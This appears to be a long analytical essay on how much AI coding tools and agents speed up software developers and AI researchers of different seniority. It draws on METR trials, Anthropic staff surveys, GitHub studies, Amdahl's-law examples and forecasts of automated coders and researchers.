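Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best evidence against a reversal in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, covering autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Code updates rose by 40% with autocomplete and by 180% with all three kinds of tool. The effects were larger for less active developers, though still large for the most active. Activity is a poor measure of skill, since a senior engineer may write little code, but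 if agents strongly favoured experts, the most active developers would probably have gained the most.

Reviews of the research don't settle the matter either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found six papers that dealt with developers' experience. Five suggested that juniors benefit more, while the sixth suggested that only experienced developers benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that none of the studies it covers compares different generations of AI while holding developers' experience and task difficulty constant.

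It is too early to say that agents reversed the pattern of beginners gaining more from AI. Skilled people already gained more than less skilled people in Kenya with a chat assistant in 2023, and on GitHub before the end of 2024, when few developers used agents. The kind of task probably matters at least as much as the kind of tool. Agents may still favour experts indirectly, because people use them for longer and vaguer tasks, where more can go wrong before anyone notices.

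Data on scientists by career stage shows who uses agents, but not how much they gain from them. In a study that included economists, political scientists and public health researchers, Anthropic found that just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents at least weekly. The rate for tenured professors was less than half that. Professors may have less to gain, or they may write less code and leave it to their students.

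### From percentage gains to research progress

The "experts" in these studies fall well short of the strongest staff at a frontier developer. At Microsoft, the cutoff between newer and longer-serving developers was somewhere between two and four years at the company. In Kenya, the median owner had been in business for one year. A new researcher at Anthropic might well count as highly skilled by most of these standards, so the studies are better evidence about the gap between an average programmer and that researcher than about the gap between that researcher and a senior colleague. Daniotti and colleagues noted in 2025 that the effect on elite programmers, who are most likely to make breakthroughs, still needed study.

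*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited only experienced developers. Trials like this get closer to the right population but have no beginners for comparison.

In Anthropic's session data, success rates rose mostly between novice and intermediate, and little between intermediate and expert. Few people at a frontier developer are novices at the work they are hired to do. If the same pattern holds there, a recent hire and a senior researcher would succeed about equally often when they give an agent the same task. The senior researcher's advantage would then lie mostly in choosing the task, which these success rates don't measure.

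A percentage gain also doesn't measure how much the person was contributing before. Suppose a junior researcher contributes one unit of progress a month and gains 40% from AI, while a senior researcher contributes eight units and gains 10%. The junior adds 0.4 units and the senior adds 0.8, twice as much. In the support centre, beginners had the larger gain in both percentage and absolute terms, because the best workers gained nothing. In research, where one good decision can save a team months, even a small percentage gain for the person making such decisions could matter more than a large one for a new hire.

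Some of the beginner's gain may also create work for somebody else. Senior developers often review juniors' pull requests, so if AI doubles the number of requests, it also gives the seniors more to review. A study that counts each person's output separately would record a large gain for the junior and perhaps a small loss for the senior, without showing that one caused the other. Daniotti and co-authors acknowledge that they did not account for such effects between colleagues.

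An AI developer could learn more than any of these studies show by measuring uplift separately for each job level, in the same months and with the same model. A single average for all staff could stay the same while the gains moved from the people who run experiments to the people who choose them. The developer would also need to record the time senior staff spend checking juniors' AI-assisted work, and to count completed research results as well as code.

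## What AI assistance does for expert developers and AI researchers

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR with 16 programmers, each a regular contributor to a large open-source project. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 code updates to it. The typical project was ten years old and had over a million lines of code. These programmers resemble established engineers at a frontier AI developer more closely than support agents or early Copilot users do, but the trial covered general software work, not AI research.

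### The trial that found a slowdown

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

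The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours on average. The jobs where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the fact that the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and their forecasts were even further off, averaging 39% and 38% less time, respectively.

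The developers could tell long jobs from short ones. Their predictions for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they could not tell whether AI had made a job shorter, which is a serious problem for any survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it when it did not help. They knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and over half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an agent working alone, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed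 human review.

The study had only sixteen participants, and the models they used are now well out of date. Developers also chose which tasks to submit, which limits the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back large open-ended projects and work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Random assignment made the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but the study could not measure AI's effect on the tasks they withheld.

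### Developers who would not work without AI

This problem became much worse in the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 jobs. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

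METR called its data "very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

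Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI saves 20% over all ten, but if the developer leaves the two jobs where AI helps most out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the jobs and developers missing from the trial. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. But nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing jobs.

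Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a job had taken. One developer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high. This seems right, but the trial can't show whether the true gain was 10% or 100%. A frontier laboratory would have even more trouble running such a trial, since its staff rely on AI more than almost anyone.

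### Time saved and value gained

AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so even an accurate measurement of time saved can give the wrong idea of productivity. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work a person would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth overall. If people divide their time sensibly, uplift in value should fall between the other two.

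METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, so output rises from four pull requests to eight, while the number of documents stays at four.

- The old work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.
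- The new work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

The three figures move further apart as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. If a pull request took five hours and AI cut that to one, the figures would be 67%, 200% and 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that somebody does only because AI made it quick. An elaborate dashboard that would have taken a week by hand may take an hour with AI, but the person has not gained a week's worth of research.

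METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On METR's three questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

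Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among different programmers. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

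The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has published more figures on its staff's productivity than other developers have. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the 16 people surveyed estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 152%. An earlier survey of heavy users, apparently in the card for Opus 4.5, found the same median but a mean of more than three times the output, according to a post by wunan on the forum LessWrong. Including lighter users seems to have lowered the mean, even though the newer model was stronger.

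In Anthropic's later poll about Mythos Preview, the median answer was four times the output on projects that people would have worked on regardless of AI. Literal answers should understate the gain in value, because they cover only those projects. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the work they do now instead, which would make their answers too high.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how much these quantities can differ. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic says this work would not have happened without AI. The fixes were evidently useful, but if nobody had been willing to spend four years on them, they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

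METR recommends that laboratories ask about value rather than speed, and ask managers or people who study productivity instead of relying on each employee's view of their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead argues for surveying employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and have thought about AI forecasting, preferably with a third party running the survey. Managers see finished work from many people, but employees know what they would have done without AI. A laboratory could ask both groups and publish the difference between their answers.

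### From eight times the code to research output

In its June 2026 article, Anthropic measures its engineers' eightfold increase in code against two baselines, 2021 to 2025 and 2024 alone. The 2024 baseline is clearer because output per person was flat until the end of that year and then began to climb. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, plan, discuss and interpret results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the gain with a standard economic formula:

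U = M^β

U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code, so any help with other work would raise U.

Kwa found that when researchers produce eight times as much code, their total output rises about threefold, almost regardless of how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is of little use without more planning and analysis, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI would have to make coding around 23 times faster to raise their code output eightfold. That would free a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will code nearly all day, and AI need only make coding about four times faster.

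Code quality affects the estimate more. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output to about twofold. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

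### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Public data suggests that much of the extra code never reaches users. Demirer and colleagues also tracked their GitHub developers' output from lines of code to finished releases. With autocomplete and both kinds of agent, lines of code rose 17-fold, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

They then looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

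Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the work people still have to do in reviewing code, combining it and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. A value below 1 means that neither can fully replace the other, so even unlimited code would produce a limited amount of finished software without more human effort.

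If GitHub developers had spent half their time coding, a 17-fold rise in lines of code would mean a fourfold rise in output under Kwa's formula, far more than the 30% rise in releases. Releases are a crude measure of value, since a developer can improve a program many times between them. Many of these developers are also not professional researchers. Even so, the comparison is a reason to prefer the lower end of Kwa's range.

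*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI after accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same months.

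The company had given its staff a reason to inflate the number of pull requests, but they do not seem to have done so by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues say that none of this shows how valuable the added code was.

It did give each reviewer about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, but this measure misses bugs that people fix later or never notice. *Vibe Coding* reports worse results from Faros, a company that tracks engineering work. Among 22,000 developers, review time,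 bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

Anthropic has also found that human code review is now a bottleneck. It says its staff now produce far more proposals and prototypes than the company can pursue.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers more direct evidence of results in AI research. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026) reports that, by April 2026, four recent improvements were credited to AI agents. Ideas from the contest can matter at the frontier, and developers have used one of them, the Muon optimiser, to train very large models. But agents may have seen relevant solutions in their training data. METR (2026) adds that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people tend to report the successes.

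| Source | People | Measure | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Time per job | 19% longer |
| METR, follow-up | 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | Time per job | 18% shorter, not significant |
| METR, follow-up | 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Time per job | 4% shorter, not significant |
| METR, survey | 349 technical workers, 2026 | Speed, self-reported | 3 times |
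| METR, survey | The same workers | Value, self-reported | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic | 130 research staff, March 2026 | Output, self-reported | 4 times |
| Anthropic | Its engineers, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code merged | 8 times |
| He and colleagues | Developers at one company, to April 2026 | Pull requests | About 1.5 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | GitHub developers, 2022 to 2026 | Releases | 1.3 times |

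### The missing figures on seniority

No frontier laboratory appears to have published its staff's productivity gains by seniority. Anthropic gave one median for its 130 research staff. Individual gains in the Opus 4.6 survey ranged from 30% to 700%, but Anthropic did not say whether the person at the top was a new hire or a team leader. Its code figures are averages across everyone who contributed code.

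The best substitute is data from an ordinary software company that He and colleagues studied. After adopting AI, engineers below senior level wrote 27% more pull requests, senior engineers 42% more, and staff engineers, the next level up, 39% more. The differences between engineering levels were not statistically significant. Managers wrote 86% more, probably because they had written little code before and AI let them do more.

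However, pull requests measure only part of a senior person's job. Kwa's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a junior researcher spent 70% of their time coding before AI and a senior one spent 20%, and AI increased the code output of both eightfold. The junior's total output would rise 4.3-fold and the senior's 1.5-fold. If AI also made them 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the figures would be 4.6 and 1.9. These shares of time are invented, but Anthropic could ask its staff for the real ones.

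### Familiarity with the code

METR's first trial may have found a slowdown because AI does little for people on work they already know. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the common interpretation that AI does little for skilled people.

Becker and colleagues at METR had developers rate their experience with each type of task before starting it. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, and more on tasks they could do from memory. Differences in general skill cannot easily explain this, because the same people did both kinds of task. One developer said of a specialised part of a project that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, using a version-control feature for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. The ratings cover only the second half of the tasks, so the evidence is moderate at best.

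Developers in the trial compared the AI to a new contributor, who may be competent but edits the wrong place or doesn't know that old data depends on an odd line of code. METR's contractors were in a similar position when they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern. AI adoption increased developers' pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. Older code usually has more undocumented history, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

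In METR's follow-up, the new recruits seem to have gained less from AI than the returning developers. They should have gained more, because they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, and the returning developers may have had more practice with AI or chosen different tasks.

If familiarity does matter this much, a threshold based on the strongest staff would have to specify what those people are working on. An engineer might need one hour to make a change in familiar code and six hours to make one in another team's code. If each change takes 1.2 hours with AI, the engineer takes 20% longer in the familiar code but is five times faster in the other team's. A laboratory that tested its best engineers only on their own systems would conclude that AI was useless to them, even if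 it let them work productively across the whole company.

Familiarity also changes over time. An AI agent could gain some from better documentation or access to old discussions, even if the underlying model didn't improve. Engineers may lose familiarity with their systems if they only direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves, and one Anthropic employee reported having written none for about five months. These engineers would then take longer to do the same work without AI, so their measured uplift would rise even if the model had not improved.

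## How the choice of researcher changes when a threshold is crossed

No published figures break down staff's gains by seniority, so nobody can calculate how much sooner a model would cross a real threshold if the developer had named a junior researcher instead of a senior one. A hypothetical laboratory can still show how much the choice matters and which numbers the difference depends on.

### The share of the job that AI speeds up

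This example uses made-up numbers for a hypothetical laboratory where AI makes some work, mostly writing code and running experiments, five times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. The faster work takes up 80% of an entry-level researcher's time, 55% of a mid-career research engineer's and 30% of the strongest staff's.

If AI speeds up a share f of someone's work s times, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

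1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a task is accelerated. Out of every 100 hours of the entry-level researcher's work, AI cuts 80 to 16 and leaves the other 20 unchanged, for a total of 36 hours and a speed-up of 2.78. The speed-up is 1.79 for the mid-career engineer and 1.32 for the strongest staff. If the threshold is a twofold speed-up, the model crosses it only for the entry-level researcher.

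When s is 5, anyone who spends at least 62.5% of their time on the affected work reaches a twofold speed-up. The mid-career result is fragile because misjudging the share of time the engineer spends on that work by eight percentage points would reverse it.

Faster AI helps some people much more than others. The entry-level researcher works twice as fast overall once AI does the affected work 2.7 times as fast, while the mid-career engineer needs AI to do it 11 times as fast. The strongest staff can't reach twofold through faster coding alone. Even if coding took no time, the other 70% of their work would remain, and they would be only 1.43 times as fast. They would reach twofold if coding stayed five times as fast and AI also made their other work 1.6 times as fast. If the threshold is based on the strongest staff, modest help with planning and interpreting results therefore matters more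 than any further speedup in coding.

Amdahl's law applies when people keep doing the same mix of work, so it measures what METR calls uplift on old tasks. Suppose instead that everyone divides their time as before and gets five times as much of the affected work done. For the strongest staff, the new workload would have taken 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 times as long without AI, which is their uplift on new tasks. If the value of their work follows the same kind of formula that Kwa used for code, it rises by a factor of 5 to the power of 0.3, or about 1.62.

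| Invented laboratory | Entry-level researcher | Mid-career research engineer | Strongest staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI makes five times as fast | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Uplift on old tasks | 2.78 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| Uplift in value | 3.62 | 2.42 | 1.62 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The same model, helping the same people, crosses a twofold threshold for one, two or all three groups, depending on how the developer defines uplift. A developer that names the researcher but not the kind of uplift could defend any of these results.

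### Counting people or counting output

Now suppose the laboratory has 100 people. The strongest 20 produce 60% of the value, and the other 80, all entry-level researchers, produce 40%. As before, AI speeds up the strongest researchers by a factor of 1.32 and the entry-level researchers by a factor of 2.78.

The average by headcount is 0.8 × 2.78 + 0.2 × 1.32, or 2.49. The average weighted by contribution is 0.4 × 2.78 + 0.6 × 1.32, or 1.90. A developer that averaged its staff's answers would conclude that the model had crossed a twofold threshold, although the laboratory's output had not quite doubled. The median, which Anthropic reports for its research staff, would be 2.78, even further from the change in output.

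One average is above two and the other below it only if the strongest fifth of researchers produce more than 53% of the value. At 53%, each of them produces about four and a half times as much as a junior colleague, and at 60%, six times as much.

Published guesses about real laboratories fall on both sides of that line. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. The forecast was research for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. AI Futures (2025), which published the scenario, uses a ratio in its later forecasting model that compares only the value of the experiments that top and median researchers choose to run. By mid-2026 it put this ratio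 at about four.

If the strongest fifth were 6.25 times as productive as everyone else, the weighted average would be 1.89. If they were four times as productive, it would be 2.05. Both multiples are guesses made for other purposes, and they describe the very best person. A whole fifth of the staff can hardly be that productive, so the true figure for a top fifth is probably lower, which makes it more likely that the two averages would agree.

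Weighting changes results in real data too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown, and shows that the same 246 jobs support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". In METR's follow-up, the time saved by returning developers is 18% or 25%, depending on whether the method gives long jobs extra weight. The first trial's data are also compatible with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of the jobs, so an average is a poor guide to how many people or tasks benefit.

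A threshold that doesn't specify a researcher can have the same problem. Clymer and colleagues compare giving up a laboratory's AI agents with laying off half its researchers and engineers, but they do not specify which half. If the invented laboratory laid off 50 of its juniors, it would lose 25% of its output, and an AI would match that loss if it made the whole laboratory 1.33 times as productive. If the 50 included all the strongest staff, the laboratory would lose 75%, and the AI would have to make it four times as productive. If the 50 were chosen at random, which seems the natural reading, the AI would have to make it twice as productive.

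### From a multiple to a date

If one standard requires a time horizon k times as long as another, and time horizons double every T months, a model reaches the harder standard later by

T × log₂(k) months

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. If k is 16 (an invented value) and T is four months, the gap is four doublings, or 16 months.

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to do the same work. Suppose a threshold requires AI to succeed half the time at tasks a particular person can do in a day. METR's scale uses contractors' times, so a maintainer's day of work counts as 5 to 18 days. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the latest rate Newsroom America reports, AI would cross the threshold 9 to 17 months later if that person is a maintainer than if they are a contractor.

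The gap depends on the period used to estimate the trend. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times from its enlarged set of tasks, using older estimates for models before 2023.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Gap if k is 5 | Gap if k is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | Latest reported figure | 9 months | 17 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 10 months | 18 months |
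| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 15 months | 27 months |

All these gaps come from familiarity with the code, not seniority. A junior engineer who had spent a year on one system would be closer to the maintainer than a senior engineer who had just joined the team.

The doubling time is more certain than the date on which AI reaches any particular standard. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the latest pace. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring every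 date forward by one and a half to two months.

AI Futures suspects that more skilled people timed the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If they did, an ordinary contractor would take longer on those tasks than the recorded times, and AI is improving faster than METR's trend suggests.

The success rate a developer requires can matter as much as the researcher it names. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes horizons four to six times shorter, which delays the crossing by 8 to 10 months if horizons keep doubling every four months, the latest pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, models will have horizons of years to decades at 50% success, but probably only hours or days at 90%. That gap is far larger, since going from a working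 day to a working year takes eight doublings, or 32 months at the same pace. If the success rate isn't stated, people who disagree about when a threshold will be crossed could easily think they disagree about the researcher's seniority when they actually disagree about how reliable the AI must be.

The formula also assumes a steady trend. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) allows for each doubling to take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before, which would change the invented 16-month gap to 14 or 19 months. Growth may slow because developers have sharply increased reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and cannot keep multiplying it once it takes up much of their computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. In its November update, METR still found exponential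 growth in some capabilities. For tasks of two to 30 minutes, the formula fails even if the trend is steady, because Fithian found them almost equally hard for AI.

### Why replacing a junior may come after speeding up a senior

AI will not necessarily pass the entry-level standard before the senior ones. It does in the invented laboratory, but only because juniors there spend more time on work that AI speeds up. Seniority is not a variable in Amdahl's law. If a senior engineer still spent 65% of the week on the affected work, while a junior spent 40% on it and the rest on meetings and learning the systems, AI would make the senior 2.1 times as fast and the junior 1.5 times. At the company that He and colleagues studied, senior engineers may have gained slightly more than those below them.

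The order is even less certain when one threshold concerns uplift and another concerns replacement. AI replaces a junior only when it can do everything in the job, including handling vague requests and noticing that a result looks wrong. In the invented laboratory, AI does not speed up 20 of the entry-level researcher's 100 hours. Better AI coding could make this person nearly five times as fast, but the laboratory would still need someone for those 20 hours. The senior engineer who codes for 65% of the week would have doubled in speed well before then. A developer that used junior replacement as an early warning of that speed-up would get the warning after it had happened.

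AI's mistakes delay replacement further. Suppose a junior's weekly assignment has ten steps, and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes only about 60% of assignments without a mistake. A senior colleague who checks each step can still save a lot of time with this AI, but the laboratory can't let it do the job unsupervised. To complete 90% of assignments without a mistake, the AI would have to get each step right about 99% of the time.

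The order can change again under a looser meaning of replacement, in which AI replaces a researcher once it alone produces as much as the person alone, even if it does some parts badly. Great speed at coding can then make up for weak judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason this way about the median researcher at a leading AI company. In their central case, AI replaces this researcher up to three months before it meets their standard for the best coder, although its research judgement is only at the 25th percentile. It meets the best-coder standard later because that standard also demands enormous speed.

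### Forecasts that use the best engineer or researcher

Companies' frameworks have often compared AI with junior or mid-career staff, while forecasters usually compare it with the best. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The definition does not include choosing what to work on. In April 2025, the median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for three professional forecasters.

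Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated how the required time horizon depends on whose completion times are used. The superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months if the times came from the best humans, with strong incentives, doing real work, and about ten years if they came from METR's contractors doing METR's tasks. That makes k equal to 20. At Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of four and a half months, using the same horizon figure for both would put the two crossings 19 months apart.

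But the two forecasters differed by more than that. Jurkovic thought a time horizon of six weeks would be enough, while Lifland thought it would have to be ten years, an 80-fold difference, or 28 months. Lifland's own 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Most of this uncertainty would remain even if the human were described exactly, because nobody knows how a time horizon translates into the ability to do a job.

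Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" that also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments will follow. They estimate that human researchers working alone would need about four years to get from the coder to the researcher. With the superhuman coder helping, their median estimate is about four months. They also give a 15% chance that the first AI to meet the coding standard already meets the research standard. If AI greatly accelerates research, the choice between the best engineer and the best researcher matters less to the date, because the doubling time shrinks between the two crossings.

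That short gap depends on how much a superhuman coder speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast and research about five times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, this would require coding to take up 81% of the research process. They instead based the fivefold figure on guesses about how a laboratory would reorganise once code took almost no time to write. The laboratory could give all its computing power to one urgent project at a time, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they wasted a run. *Takeoff Forecast* multiplies the guessed speedups from these changes to get 5.8 and rounds down to five.

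*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that any work AI does not speed up should end up taking most of the time. The objection is strong against the superhuman coder, which leaves humans to choose the experiments. It is weaker against the superhuman researcher, because if AI does every part of the work faster, the fraction sped up, f, is 1 and Amdahl's formula imposes no ceiling. Any limit on progress would then have to come from outside the staff's work, most likely from computing power.

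In December 2025 AI Futures replaced both milestones with less demanding ones. An "Automated Coder" has to match the output of a project's entire human coding staff working without AI. The new superhuman researcher has to match the top researcher's judgement but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast.

AI Futures also applied its new model to the old superhuman coder milestone, and the median forecast moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, and another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need. The standard stayed the same, so changes to the model caused the whole five-year delay, which is several times longer than most of the gaps between human standards calculated above.

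The forecasts have since moved earlier. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-2026, the group judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | Human standard | Further conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 | Company's best engineer, coding only | 30 times the speed, 30 copies per engineer | Medians of 2028 to 2033 |
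| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 | Company's best researcher | 30 times the speed, 30 copies per researcher | July 2027, if the coder arrives in March 2027 |
| Automated Coder, December 2025 | Entire coding staff, working without AI | Uses at most 5% of computing power | Kokotajlo: late 2029, later mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, December 2025 | Top researcher's judgement | Also an Automated Coder | Same time as the Automated Coder or later |

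In its mid-2026 update, AI Futures gave most weight to a new method that starts from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated the current speedup at 2 times and the speedup needed for an Automated Coder at 20 times. He assumed that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, so going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current speedup were 1.04 times, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it would take 44 months. If it were 4 times, as Anthropic's staff reported, it would take 13 months. Measuring the current speedup more accurately would therefore narrow the forecast more than refining the description of the human researcher used for comparison.

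By Kokotajlo's numbers, the crossing date also depends on whether AI is compared with half a workforce or all of it. If AI doubles coding output, giving it up would reduce output as much as laying off a random half of the coders. AI would therefore already be at the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' test, if the test were applied to coding alone. The Automated Coder, which AI Futures also describes as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, would be 21 months away.

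These forecasts mostly expect AI to match the best coder before the best researcher, but the evidence for that order is mixed. One AI Futures forecaster cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research, on tasks with checkable answers. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Research judgement may be several skills that AI acquires years apart. If so, "the best researcher" would need as much explanation as "entry-level" does.

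Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes its human more carefully than most forecasts do, giving the person's skill, employer and familiarity with the work. It predicts that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a full working day for a skilled research engineer at the company who doesn't have much context on the particular task. It also predicts that research engineering will go about twice as fast, but either prediction could prove right without the other.

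### When faster staff do not mean faster research

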